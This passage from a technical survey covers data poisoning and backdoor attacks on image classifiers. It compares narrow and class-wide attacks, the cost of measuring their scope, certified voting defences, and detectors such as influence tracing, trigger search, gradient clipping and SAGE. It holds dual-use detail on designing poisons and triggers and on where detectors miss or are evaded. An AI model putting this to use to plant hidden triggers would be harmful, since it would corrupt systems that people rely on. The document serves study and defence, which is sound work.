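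The calculation works backwards through training and needs the network's state at every step. Storing all these states would take too much memory, so the algorithm saves a few and repeats parts of the training to recover the others. If training has T steps and the algorithm divides each stretch into k segments, it runs the equivalent of 1 + log_k T full trainings. For 1,000 steps and k = 10, that is four trainings, with about 30 states in memory instead of 1,000. The backward calculation takes additional computation.

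Ordinary training is often not smooth enough, so the exact gradients were often infinite or useless for improving the poisons. Engstrom and colleagues made training smoother by moving the normalisation layers, replacing one type of pooling with another and scaling down the last layer's output. These changes reduced accuracy only slightly.

They then attacked overall accuracy on CIFAR-10. Altering 1,000 of 40,000 training images lowered test accuracy from 92% to 78%, whereas the best earlier attack lowered it by less than one point under the same conditions. They trained a new network from a random start for every update to the poisons, which kept the attack from depending on a single run. The poisons also lowered the accuracy of a network without the smoothing changes from 92.8% to 82.6%.

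These results considerably weaken the claim that the exact problem is intractable, if that means that nobody can compute its gradient. They do not show that an attacker can find the best possible poisons, because following the gradient may lead to a set that is better than similar sets but not the best possible. *MathaMAGICal* also reports that the quantity the calculation carries backwards overflows during a full run.

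Engstrom and colleagues also did not require the poisons to look like ordinary pictures or keep their correct labels, and their attack had a different aim, which was to cause errors throughout the test set. But their method accepts any differentiable objective, including one that rewards misclassifying a single target and penalises errors on its neighbours. Trying that objective would directly test how narrow an attack can be.

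Finding the smallest successful attack is hard even for much simpler classifiers. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, studied an attacker who can only change training labels. They asked whether fewer than a given number of changes would allow some linear classifier to fit all the altered labels and give the target the attacker's chosen label. They proved that this question is NP-complete, so a fast method for answering it would also yield fast methods for many other problems considered hard.

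The proof turns a network of points connected by lines into a training set. Each point becomes a negative example, and each line becomes a positive example that shares one feature with each of its two endpoints and another with the target. The attacker wants the target to be negative, so they must relabel at least one endpoint of every line as positive to keep the lines positive. The smallest number of label changes is therefore the size of the smallest set of points that touches every line, and finding that set is an NP-complete problem.

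This result concerns the worst case, and real datasets can be easier. In one set of handwritten digits with thousands of examples, the researchers found that changing two labels could make the model classify a 0 as a 4. An attacker also needs only a set of changes that works, not the smallest one. The result matters more for finding the exact boundary between a narrow attack and a broad one, because that may require knowing the least poison that changes the target's classification, or the least that does so without changing its neighbours' classifications.

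### What it would cost to map the scope

An attacker can avoid these theoretical problems by measuring the scope of particular attacks. For each setting of the attack, they would design the poisons, train many networks and record the label that each network gives to every test image. If an image changes label in a fraction p of runs, then estimating p to within a margin h at 95% confidence takes about

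$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{h^2}$$

networks. The number is largest when p is one half. For a margin of 10 percentage points it is then 96. Testing 20 settings, such as five poison counts at each of four pixel limits, would take about 1,900 networks per target.

| Margin of error | Networks per setting | One target, 20 settings | 100 targets, 20 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 24 | 480 | 48,000 |
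| 10 points | 96 | 1,920 | 192,000 |
| 5 points | 384 | 7,680 | 768,000 |

Each network can label the whole test set, so adding more bystanders takes very little extra computation. The attacker also needs clean networks for comparison, but can use the same batch of them for every target. Estimating the difference between the clean and poisoned rates to within 10 percentage points could take twice as many networks in each batch as estimating one rate that precisely, because both rates are uncertain.

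This takes a lot of computing on CIFAR-10, but not a prohibitive amount. The small networks of Ilyas and colleagues each took 17 seconds to train on half the data, so training on all of it might take 34 seconds. At that speed, 1,920 networks would take about 18 hours on one graphics processor. Designing the poisons could take longer, since MetaPoison needs about six processor-hours for a set of 500, or 120 hours for 20 settings.

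Researchers have already trained this many networks. Huang and colleagues trained 1,800 for the six sets of poisoned dog images aimed at one bird image, and Xu and colleagues trained 72,000 in their main experiment, eight for each of 9,000 attacks. Neither group reports how many of the target's neighbours changed label in these networks. Saving the predictions for the rest of the test set would have shown which other images thousands of attacks affected, without any more training. With eight networks per attack, the estimate for any one neighbour could be off by 35 percentage points, but averages over many attacks would be much more precise.

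Derivatives could reduce the computation needed to design narrow attacks. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* uses the fact that one backward pass through training can provide the derivative of any weighted sum of test losses. An attacker could therefore learn from a single pass how each training image affects the total loss on all the target's neighbours. These derivatives hold for only one run, so an attacker who does not know the seed would still need repeated training.

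### Cost, chance and the choice of threshold

The boundary that Suciu and colleagues described takes a lot of computation, varies between runs and depends on a chosen threshold. These problems have different remedies. Faster hardware and better algorithms make the boundary easier to compute, and a research group can already compute it for small networks.

More computing power does not remove the variation between runs. An attacker who doesn't know the seed can at best learn the probability that each image will change label. An attacker who knows the seed and can reproduce the victim's training exactly needs to train only one copy to see which images will change label under a given set of poisons, but still has to search for poisons with a narrower effect.

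The boundary also depends on how often an image must change label before it counts as affected. Suppose an attack on one dog changes the labels of ten similar dogs: two in 90% of runs, three in 40% and five in 10%. The attack affects two bystanders if the threshold is 50% of runs, five if it is 25%, and all ten if it is 5%. On average, the attack mislabels 3.5 bystanders per run.

A second threshold sets how many images an attack must affect to count as class-targeted. Suciu and colleagues described a broad attack as one that affects much of the target's class, but gave no number. In a class of 1,000 test images of dogs, 50 misclassified images might count as a large side effect of a narrow attack or as a weak attack on the class. Researchers cannot compute the right threshold, but they can make the choice less important by publishing the probability of a changed label for every test image,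 so that readers can apply their own thresholds.

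## Proofs and certificates for one image and for many

A proof can cover every attack within a given poison budget, while experiments can measure only the attacks that someone has tried. The proof's implications for attacks on one image or on many depend on whether the attacker chooses the poison before or after learning which image to attack.

### One poison set per image, or one for all

Let e(S′, x) be 1 if a classifier trained on the dataset S′ mislabels image x, and 0 otherwise. There are two natural ways to measure the worst an attacker can do:

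$$R_{one}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{S'}\,e(S',x)\Big],\qquad R_{many}=\max_{S'}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[e(S',x)\big].$$

Both maxima are over every training set that the attacker can produce by changing at most b examples. In R_one, the attacker can choose a different poison set for each image after seeing it, so R_one is the share of images that are vulnerable. In R_many, the attacker must use the same poison set for all the images, so R_many is the largest share that can fail together. R_many can't exceed R_one, but it can be much smaller.

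Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, study R_one, and one of their proofs includes an example in which the two measures are far apart. Half the data points lie on a circle at height 1 and are labelled "+". The other half lie on a circle at height −1 and are labelled "−". The classifier is a plane through the point midway between the circles' centres. The attacker flips the labels of all training points in a short arc around the target and in the diametrically opposite arc on the other circle. A tilted plane now fits the altered data perfectly and mislabels the target.

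If each arc holds 1% of the data, the attacker flips 2% of the labels and the new plane mislabels about 2% of all points. But any point can be the centre of an arc, so every point is vulnerable and R_one is close to 100%. R_many is at most about 4% for a learner that picks the plane with the fewest training errors. The original plane gets only 2% of the altered labels wrong, so the chosen plane gets at most 2% wrong. The altered labels differ from the clean ones on 2% of points, so the chosen plane can get at most 4% of the clean labels wrong.

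A narrower attack also needs less poison in this example. Halving the arcs halves the number of flipped labels and the number of mislabeled points, as long as training points remain on either side of the target. Suciu and colleagues expected the opposite for neural networks, where sparing the neighbours might take more poison.

### How much poison a learner can withstand

In their main theorem, Gao and colleagues prove that any type of classifier that is learnable without an attack remains learnable with one if the budget b grows more slowly than the number of training examples m, so that the poisoned share shrinks towards zero. The learner can also certify most of its predictions, which means stating how many changed examples each could withstand. They assume that training and test examples are independent draws from the same source, and that some classifier of the given type labels everything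 correctly. They also allow the learner to output a vote among several classifiers instead of a single one.

The simplest version of the proof splits the training set into √(bm) groups and trains a classifier on each. With m = 1,000,000 examples and an attack budget of b = 100, that makes 10,000 groups of 100 examples. The attacker can reach at most 100 groups, or 1% of the votes. As m grows for a fixed b, the groups get larger and the attacker's share of the votes shrinks.

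An attacker who doesn't know the learner's random choices is easier to resist, because the learner can train one classifier on a small random sample. In the same example, a sample of 100 contains a poison at most 1% of the time. But this method gives no certificates, and it fails if the attacker knows which examples the learner will draw.

If b is a fixed share of m, however small, the guarantee can fail completely. Gao and colleagues used the two circles to prove that for any learner whose error on clean data falls towards zero as the number of examples grows, there is a data source for which R_one is close to 1.

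Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, found the lowest error any learner can guarantee when the attacker replaces a fixed share η of the examples. If a perfect classifier exists, that error is

$$\varepsilon=\Theta(d\,\eta).$$

Here Θ means "up to a constant factor", and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that classifiers of the given type can label in every possible way. For the planes in the example, d is 3, so an attacker with 2% of the data could keep even the best learner's error at a few percent or more for some data source.

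The two theorems concern different learners, so they do not conflict, even though one allows an error close to 100% where the other bounds it at a few percent. A learner whose clean error falls towards zero must eventually fit even a short arc of unusual labels, since the arc might be genuine. Resisting the attack therefore means giving up some of that accuracy. Feldman's theory of memorisation described a similar trade-off for rare images.

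In the second setting that Hanneke and colleagues studied, even the best classifier can make errors, as in image recognition. A learner can then keep its error below a constant multiple of the best classifier's error, plus a term of order dη. They also proved that, for every deterministic learner, an attacker can in some case raise the error to at least twice the best classifier's.

These bounds are of little use for deep networks. A network that can fit any two-way labeling of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images has a VC dimension of at least 50,000. With one poisoned image, η is 1/50,000, so dη is at least 1, and an error rate can't exceed 1.

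### Certificates from voting networks

A certificate for a particular image depends on how the trained classifiers vote on it, so it doesn't need the VC dimension. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into k separate parts and trains one network on each. A fixed rule, such as one based on the sum of an image's pixel values, assigns each image to a part, so poisoning one image can't change where the others go. The networks then vote on each test image, and ties go to the class listed first.

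Adding or removing a training image changes one part and therefore at most one vote. If class c wins with n_c votes, the result can withstand

$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

such changes. The term in square brackets adds 1 when the rival class c′ comes earlier in the list and would win a tie.

Suppose 50 networks vote on a picture of a dog, with 30 votes for "dog", 14 for "cat" and 6 for other classes. Seven poisons can turn at most seven "dog" votes into "cat" votes, which leaves "dog" ahead by 23 to 21. Eight can force a tie at 22, which "cat" wins because it comes before "dog" in CIFAR-10's class list. If the rival were "frog", which comes after "dog", the attacker would need nine.

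This count applies to images the attacker adds or removes, and to altered images that stay in the same part. Altering an image so that it moves to another part changes two networks, so in general the certificate guarantees the label against only three altered images. The certificate is also pessimistic, because it is calculated as if a single poison gave the attacker complete control of a network's vote.

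Using 50 networks on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified that at least half of the test images would still be classified correctly after up to nine training images were added or removed. But the single-image attacks described earlier often alter 500 training images. Accuracy without poison was only 70%, because each network learned from about 1,000 images. With 250 networks, accuracy fell to 56%, and the certificate for at least half of the test images covered only five additions or removals.

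The certificates are much larger if the attacker can change only labels, because the networks can then learn features from all the images without using labels. Together, 1,000 networks achieved 89% accuracy and a median certificate of 392 label flips. That guarantee doesn't cover clean-label attacks, which change the pixels.

Later work refines this approach. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each training image in several networks to obtain stronger guarantees. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, if its conjecture about the limits of robustness is true and the networks need as little data as possible to learn. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, both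 sample the data and add random noise to it. Their guarantees can account for limits on the size of each pixel change as well as the number of poisons, so they suit clean-label attacks better.

### Why two vulnerable images may not fail together

Levine and Feizi let the attacker use the whole budget separately against each test image, so their certificates concern R_one. The certificates also bound joint failure, because if 7,000 images are each safe against five changes, no attack with five changes can affect any of them. Each remaining image may be vulnerable, but one poison set may not be able to affect them all.

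Six networks and two photographs of airplanes are enough to show this:

| Network | First photograph | Second photograph |
|---|---|---|
| A | Airplane | Ship |
| B | Airplane | Ship |
| C | Airplane | Truck |
| D | Ship | Airplane |
| E | Ship | Airplane |
| F | Truck | Airplane |

"Airplane" wins both votes by 3 to 2, and it also wins ties because it comes first in the list. An attacker who controls network A can change the first photograph's label to "ship" by 3 votes to 2. The second photograph keeps its label, because A wasn't voting for "airplane" there. Networks B and C can also change only the first photograph's label, and D, E and F can change only the second's. One poison can therefore change either label but not both, while two poisons, one in A's part and one in D's, can change both.

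In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) compute the largest number of predictions that an attacker can change at once by searching over the sets of networks the attacker could control. The exact search is NP-hard, so for the image datasets they divide the test images into smaller groups, bound each group separately and add the results. The total may be higher than the true maximum but can't be lower.

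The table gives their bounds for 50 networks and 10,000 test images. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small grayscale images of clothing in ten classes.

| Dataset | Images added or removed | Changed labels allowed by per-image certificates | Changed labels allowed by collective certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 2,732 | 2,146 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 4,680 | 4,088 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5 | 693 | 528 |
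| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 1,329 | 1,113 |

The collective bounds are 13% to 24% lower. On CIFAR-10, they still don't rule out the loss of an entire class, because they allow up to 2,146 changes and the test set has only 1,000 images of dogs. On Fashion-MNIST, five poisons can change the labels of at most 528 images, and so at most about 53% of any class.

A defender could get a tighter answer for one class by running the search on that class's images alone. Chen and colleagues note that running it on a single image gives the per-image certificate, so the same method covers both instance-targeted and class-targeted attacks. Their published results are for whole test sets.

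### Exact answers for small models

Voting certificates give bounds on what the worst attack can do. Researchers have also tried to calculate this exactly, but so far that has required much simpler models or idealised networks.

In November 2025, Gupta and colleagues published a proof that finding the smallest label-changing attack on a linear classifier is NP-complete, along with a method for bounding the size of that attack. For a lower bound, they split the training set into small groups, solve each group exactly and add up the results. For an upper bound, they add many copies of the target with the wrong label, train a classifier and count the original training examples it gets wrong.

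The tests covered 15 datasets with up to 80,136 training examples. The bounds can be very far apart. When the task was to distinguish pullovers from shirts in Fashion-MNIST, with 10,800 training images, the lower bound averaged 0.01 label changes and the upper bound 1,390. The upper bound is also larger than a real attacker would need, because it counts training images that even a clean linear classifier would get wrong. The method handles one target at a time. In principle, adding a condition for each image in a class would extend it to the whole class, but the tests don't include this.

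In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (February 2026), Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues assume full knowledge in the strictest sense, including the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. They write the attacker's changes, every training step and the final predictions as a single optimisation problem. Solving it gives the worst possible attack and a proof that no other attack does more damage. If the solver runs out of time, it still provides a valid bound.

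Their objective adds up the errors on any chosen test set,

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{x\in T}\mathbb{1}\big[F_\theta(x)\neq y_x\big],$$

so T can hold one image or a whole class. It would also be possible to require that the target changes label while its neighbours keep theirs. The solver could then find the smallest number of poisons for a truly instance-targeted attack, which is the quantity that no experiment has measured. Sosnin and colleagues do not try this.

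However, the models are tiny, each a single linear layer trained on 80 to 320 examples with at most ten features. On an artificial dataset of 100 points, the solver proved within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker could flip fewer than six labels. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) describes a less exact method that bounds the effect of poison during ordinary training and can handle larger models. On Sosnin and colleagues' small problems, existing methods of this kind could not guarantee that any test prediction would stay correct.

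Infinitely wide networks also allow exact answers, because their training depends only on fixed average inner products between the gradients of different examples. The same kind of quantity determines how far poison spreads in the one-step formula. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) used this property to calculate exact certificates against label flips, both for single predictions and for whole test sets. They tested networks that classify the points of a graph, such as members of a social network. The method can handle only a few hundred labeled points.

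The collective certificates showed that, for most network designs, the worst-case damage stopped growing over a middle range of budgets, so extra label flips gained the attacker little. This pattern was new for such attacks. Per-image certificates can't establish it because they don't show which predictions can fail together.

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, made the per-image calculation fast enough for CIFAR-10 and combined it with voting. They calculate how many label flips each network can withstand, rather than assuming that one wrong label controls its vote. With this method, ten infinitely wide networks had a median certificate up to 26.5% larger than that of 1,000 networks under the old assumption.

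### What the guarantees cover in deep networks

Voting certificates apply to real deep networks only when a group of them is trained in a particular way, which lowers accuracy, and they cover only very small poison budgets. They don't cover a single network trained on all the data, which is what Suciu and colleagues attacked. The exact results for infinitely wide networks may also be a poor guide to how poison spreads in ordinary ones, since models with fixed inner products are less locally elastic than real networks. In experiments, Gao and colleagues found that convolutional networks were more vulnerable to single-image attacks than some less accurate methods, and that two common ways of limiting overfitting did not help.

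Worst-case bounds also do not show how many predictions a particular attack actually changes. Suppose someone adds five poisons to the CIFAR-10 training set of the 50 voting networks to change the predicted label of one photograph. The per-image certificates identify 7,268 test images whose predictions cannot change. Under the collective certificate, at most 2,146 of the others can change. Both guarantees hold whether the attack changes only the intended prediction or two thousand, so the defender would have to compare the clean and poisoned classifiers' predictions to find out which happened.

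## Detection studies: can a defender tell a narrow attack from a broad one?

A defender who suspects poisoning rarely has a clean classifier for comparison. Some defenders have the training set but don't know which images are poisoned, while others have only the trained network. None of them knows the attacker's goal, so detection methods rely on assumptions about how an attack works and which images it affects.

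### Tracing a prediction back to its training images

In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) try to identify the image an attacker targeted. They reason that an attacker who can add only a few training images needs them to influence the target's prediction very strongly. An ordinary test image usually gets its label from the weak influence of many training images, so a test image that depends on an unusual number of very influential training images is a likely target. The defender needs the training set and copies of the network saved during training, but no images known to be clean.

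Older methods estimate influence from the inner product of two gradients, as in the one-step formula from the theory section. A poison's gradient shrinks once the network has learned the poison's label, so these methods can give a successful poison a low influence score. Hammoudeh and Lowd showed this by adding 150 handwritten zeros, labeled "airplane", to 10,000 pictures of frogs and airplanes. The trained networks labeled every new zero "airplane", but none of four older methods consistently ranked the added zeros among the five most influential training images.

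Their correction divides each gradient by its length, which leaves only its direction. The influence of training image z_i on test image x is then

$$v_i(x)=\sum_{t}\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\cos\big(\nabla_\theta\ell(z_i,\theta_t),\ \nabla_\theta\ell(x,\theta_t)\big),$$

where t runs over the saved copies, η_t is the step size and b is the number of images in a batch. The loss on x uses the label that the finished network gives it, because the defender doesn't know whether that label is right. The correction is especially useful against narrow attacks. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the older methods favour training images that affect many predictions over those that affect only a few.

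They then convert each influence into an anomaly score,

$$\sigma_i=\frac{v_i-\mathrm{median}(v)}{Q(v)},$$

where Q is a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely change. Test images are ranked by their κ-th largest score, with κ = 2 for image poisoning and κ = 10 for triggers. A single influential training image is therefore not enough to make a test image suspicious. This should help the defender avoid false alarms on rare but legitimate test images, some of which depend on one near-duplicate in the training set, as Feldman and Zhang found.

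### One target and many targets

For the single-image test, Hammoudeh and Lowd used Convex Polytope, the attack that surrounds its target in feature space. They included 50 poisons in a training set of 25,000 CIFAR-10 images from five classes. In each trial, they ranked the target among 450 other test images. With one target, their score equals one divided by the target's rank, and it averaged 0.83 over four pairs of classes. Second place scores 0.5, so the target must have come first in at least about two thirds of the trials.

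In the test with many targets, 150 of 10,000 training images carried a faint trigger, and 35 triggered test images were mixed with 250 others. The score here is 1 if every triggered image ranks above all the others, and it ranged from 0.78 to 1.00 across six combinations of classes and triggers. A version that normalises each layer's gradient separately scored at least 0.97 on triggers but only 0.48 on single targets. Which version is better depends on the kind of attack, which the defender doesn't know.

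Once the defender has a suspect, the method removes the training images with the highest anomaly scores, retrains the network and repeats until the suspect's label changes. In the single-image test, this removed 65% of the poisons and 0.02% of the clean images, and average accuracy did not change. The target's new label is weak evidence that the method works, because the procedure continues until the label changes. The trigger test is better evidence, because Hammoudeh and Lowd cleaned the data using one triggered image and then checked the others. The attack's success rate fell from 90.5% to 11.9%, or to 6.7% with the layer-by-layer version. When many targets depend on the same poisons, finding one target is therefore nearly enough to stop the whole attack.

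A defender could also try to infer the attack's scope by counting the test images with anomalous scores, since one would suggest a narrow attack and dozens a broad one. Hammoudeh and Lowd did not test this, and their single-image results don't show whether it would work. Only 450 of the 5,000 test images served as non-targets, so many of the target's nearest neighbours were probably missing from the ranking. The cleaning also left about a third of the poisons in place, and they did not check whether similar images kept a wrong label.

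The method has trouble detecting attacks with fewer than κ poisons, and attacks whose poisons make up about 10% of the training set, because poisons that common don't stand out. Several of the class-wide attacks described earlier used at least that much poison. Deliberate evasion was less of a problem. When the attacker designed the poisons to look less influential, the target's average rank worsened only from 1.16 to 1.28.

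A worse failure occurs when the network already classifies the suspect image correctly. Hammoudeh and Lowd took a trigger meant to make the network classify cars as dogs and put it on test pictures of dogs. The poison then made the network more confident in the correct answer. Depending on the trigger, the defense could mistake such a picture for a target 5% to 20% of the time. Cleaning would then continue until the network misclassified the picture, which removed so much clean data that average accuracy fell by up to 21%. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest that a person check the suspect's true label first.

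### A trigger for one class that works on others

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, consider a defender who has only the finished network and a small set of clean images. For every source class s and every other label t, the defender looks for the smallest pattern v that changes most of the class to that label:

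$$\min_v\ \|v\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x\in D_s}\mathbb{1}\big[F(x+v)=t\big]\ \ge\ \pi.$$

For each ordered pair of classes, the defender searches for the smallest pattern that, when added to clean images from the first class, makes the network assign at least a set share of them (80% in the main experiments) to the second. Ten classes give 90 pairs. If an attacker has trained the network to respond to a faint trigger, the pattern for the attacked pair should be much smaller than the others. The defender takes the reciprocals of the 90 sizes, fits a distribution to the 81 smallest reciprocals, and calculates how likely a value as large as the largest would be without an attack. The fit leaves out the nine largest because an attack with one target class could have up to nine source classes.

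Xiang and colleagues trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 under each of four conditions. In the first two, the training set included 1,000 car pictures labeled "truck", with a four-pixel trigger in one condition and a checkerboard too faint to see in the other. In the third, it included 100 pictures with the checkerboard from each of nine classes, all labeled as the tenth. The fourth had no poison. The triggers worked on an average of 97% to 99% of the intended images, and average accuracy on clean images stayed above 91%.

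Xiang and colleagues then added the car triggers to test images from the eight classes that were neither cars nor trucks. Many of the networks also classified a large share of these images as trucks, although every poisoned image had been made from a car. They attribute this to similarities between the other classes and the source class, and write that the attack is not sufficiently "surgical". Suciu and colleagues had found the same kind of spread from one photograph to similar ones.

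The table gives the detection rates for the main version of the paper's method and for Neural Cleanse, an earlier method, which looks for a single pattern that makes the classifier give images from all other classes the same label.

| Networks tested | Xiang and colleagues | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Four-pixel trigger, cars only | 92% detected | 36% detected |
| Checkerboard, cars only | 92% detected | 16% detected |
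| Checkerboard, nine source classes | 100% detected | 100% detected |
| No poison | 100% correctly passed | 84% correctly passed |

Neural Cleanse works well when the attacker used every class as a source and poorly when the attacker used only one. A single-source trigger also affected images from other classes, but evidently too unevenly for the attack to look like one on all classes. The effect was still enough to cause confusion about the source. With the checkerboard trigger and cars as the source class, the new method identified the target label "truck" in all 25 networks but named the wrong source class in two. In those wrongly named classes, the trigger changed more than 88% of the images to "truck".

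Xiang and colleagues name only one source class and don't try to decide whether the attacker intended to affect others. They write that it is not easy to distinguish a single-source attack with collateral damage from a multiple-source attack. A defender can add the recovered pattern to images from each class and count how many classes it affects, but the count could be the same for both attacks. The training set would provide better evidence of intent, because the poisoned images come from one class in the single-source attack and from nine in the multiple-source attack.

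An attacker could make the distinction clearer by adding triggered pictures from the other classes with their correct labels, which would teach the network to ignore the trigger in those classes. Xiang and colleagues suggested this but did not test it. Their detector is unlikely to find an attack on a single unaltered photograph, since that attack doesn't need a pattern that causes a whole class to be misclassified.

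### Do narrow and broad poisons leave different gradients?

*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) looked for traces of poisoning during training by comparing the average gradient of the poisons with that of the clean images, using small pictures of clothing. Some poisons were pictures of dresses with coats blended into them, still labeled "dress", which contradicted what the network learned from clean coats. Their gradients were larger than the clean ones and pointed in a conflicting direction, and the conflict became clearer as the coats became more visible.

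Other poisoned images carried a white square and the label "coat". Their gradients were also large at first, but by the end of training they had shrunk and no longer conflicted with the gradients of clean images. The network could learn to link the square to "coat" without changing how it labeled ordinary clothing. Hong and colleagues expect attacks on overall accuracy to produce gradients that stay large and keep conflicting with the clean ones, and targeted attacks to produce a mixture of the two patterns. A defender can't easily use this to judge an attack's scope, because calculating the average gradients of the poisoned and clean images requires knowing which images are poisoned. The pattern was also unstable when the conflict was weak, so a defender could confuse an attack's strength with its breadth.

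The defence they tested does not require finding the poisons. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit C,

$$\tilde g=g\cdot\min\left(1,\ \frac{C}{\|g\|}\right),$$

and can also add random noise. The table shows results for two attacks on overall accuracy and two on single test examples. The last attack was on a classifier of customer purchase records, and the others were on image classifiers. Accuracy losses are relative to the accuracy of a clean model.

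| Attack | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Random wrong labels | 2.8% accuracy loss | 1.1% accuracy loss |
| Stronger attack on overall accuracy | 17.8% accuracy loss | 21.7% accuracy loss |
| One target, one poison (CIFAR-10) | 50% success | 21% success, with a 15% accuracy loss |
| One target, several poisons | 100% success | 7% success, with a 75% accuracy loss |

The defence helped against one broad attack and one narrow attack, so an attack's scope does not explain when the defence works. The number and design of the poisons matter more. Limiting the size of each gradient still lets the attacker add more poisons whose gradients point in the same direction. When the attacker could use several poisons, limiting gradients without adding noise raised the average number needed from about one to five but left the success rate above 94%. Only heavy noise stopped the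 attack, and it made the classifier nearly useless.

Larger poison gradients widened the attacks of Chen and colleagues, so limiting gradients might still keep some of the target's neighbours from changing label. Hong and colleagues recorded only whether the target changed label and how much overall accuracy fell, so we can't tell from their results whether this happens.

### Removing images that resemble known poisons

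Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, start with a defender who has already confirmed a few poisons. In their main tests, the defender has 20 verified clean images, two from each CIFAR-10 class, and two verified poisons. A network trained on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, converts every image into features. The estimated probability that image i is a poison is

$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_{j\in G}\exp(\tau\, s_{ij})\,g_j}{\sum_{j\in G}\exp(\tau\, s_{ij})},$$

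where G is the verified set, s_ij is the cosine similarity between the features of images i and j, and g_j is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image. The larger τ is, the more the estimate depends on the closest matches. The defender removes every image that scores at least 0.5. With ten times as many clean examples as poisons, a candidate has to be clearly more similar to the poisons to reach that score.

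Han and colleagues tested SAGE on feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching, with 500 poisons in each CIFAR-10 attack. SAGE found at least 480 of the poisons on average and also removed between 272 and 506 clean images. Attack success rates fell from 15–35% to 0% for feature collision, from 95–100% to 0% for Bullseye Polytope, and from 75–100% to at most 5% for gradient matching.

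The number of poisons SAGE found is stronger evidence for it than the drop in attack success. In one gradient-matching test, a rival method removed only about 200 images and found only 19 of the 500 poisons, yet attack success fell from 75% to 10% and accuracy fell by about 5 points. These effects are surprisingly large for so few removals, so the defended and undefended networks may have differed in some other way. If they did, that difference could also explain part of SAGE's apparent benefit.

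SAGE was less effective against triggers. The four trigger attacks also used 500 poisons each, and their success was measured on 9,000 test images from the other classes. SAGE lowered their success rates from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. At 46%, a trigger still works on more than 4,000 of those images. On TinyImageNet, SAGE found only about half of the Bullseye Polytope poisons, but this still lowered the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

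SAGE also causes collateral damage by removing clean images. The verified poisons come from a single class, so clean images from that class may be the most likely to be removed. If all 506 of the clean images removed came from that class, it would lose about 11% of its clean training images. Han and colleagues report overall accuracy after cleaning but not per-class accuracy.

The two verified poisons may also be hard to find. If 1% of the training set is poisoned, an inspector who never misses a poison would have to check about 200 random images to find two. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisons with altered pixels and correct labels. At that rate, an inspector would have to check more than 1,400 images. A defender who already suspects a particular target could save effort by first inspecting the training images that influence it most.

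### Comparing the methods by assumed scope

| Method | What the defender needs | What the method assumes | What happens if the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammoudeh and Lowd | Training set and saved copies of the network | A few poisons strongly influence each target | It can miss very small or very large attacks, and a false suspect can lead to heavy loss of clean data |
| Xiang and colleagues | Finished network and clean images | A faint trigger moves most of at least one class to one label | It would probably miss single-image attacks, and it can name a bystander class as the source |
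| Neural Cleanse | Finished network and clean images | A trigger moves every other class to one label | It missed most single-source attacks |
| Hong and colleagues | Control of training | Individual poisons have unusually large gradients | Several poisons can still succeed together |
| Han and colleagues | Training set and a few verified images | The remaining poisons resemble the verified ones | It could miss a varied set of poisons |

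Hong's and Han's methods don't require the defender to guess which test images the attacker wants to affect. They can therefore reduce both narrow and broad attacks, but they don't directly show how broad an attack is. Methods that identify a target or source class work only for some kinds of attack. The latent-class attack described earlier, for instance, needs its own detector.

### What a defender could measure

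Per-class accuracy is the easiest measurement, since it takes one pass through a labeled test set. For a class with 90% accuracy, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points with 1,000 test images of that class and 8 points with 50. The defender also needs to know what accuracy to expect without poison. A large unexplained drop in one class would be good evidence of broad damage, but normal accuracy in every class would not rule out a trigger or an attack on a small group of images.

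To detect narrower damage, the defender could check the nearest neighbours of a suspected target. Choosing these neighbours with a network trained on other data, as in SAGE, would be safer because poisoning can move the target in the suspect network's own feature space. The defender would then remove the suspected poisons, retrain and see which neighbours' predicted labels change. Some would change even if retraining included the poisons, so the defender would need more than one retrained copy.

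A better test would be to train one batch of networks with the suspected poisons and another without them. With the 10-point margin of error used earlier, this could take 384 networks in all. Training that many small CIFAR-10 networks would take less than four hours on one graphics processor, but if each network took a day to train, the test would take more than a year of processor time.

Finding the suspect and the poisons also takes time and computation. Hammoudeh and Lowd's method compares every training image with every test image at each saved stage of training, which requires more than a billion gradient comparisons for the 451 images in their single-target test. SAGE takes about 30 minutes to train its feature network and four minutes to check 50,000 images, not counting human inspection. Xiang and colleagues took about 12 minutes to search a finished network for triggers.

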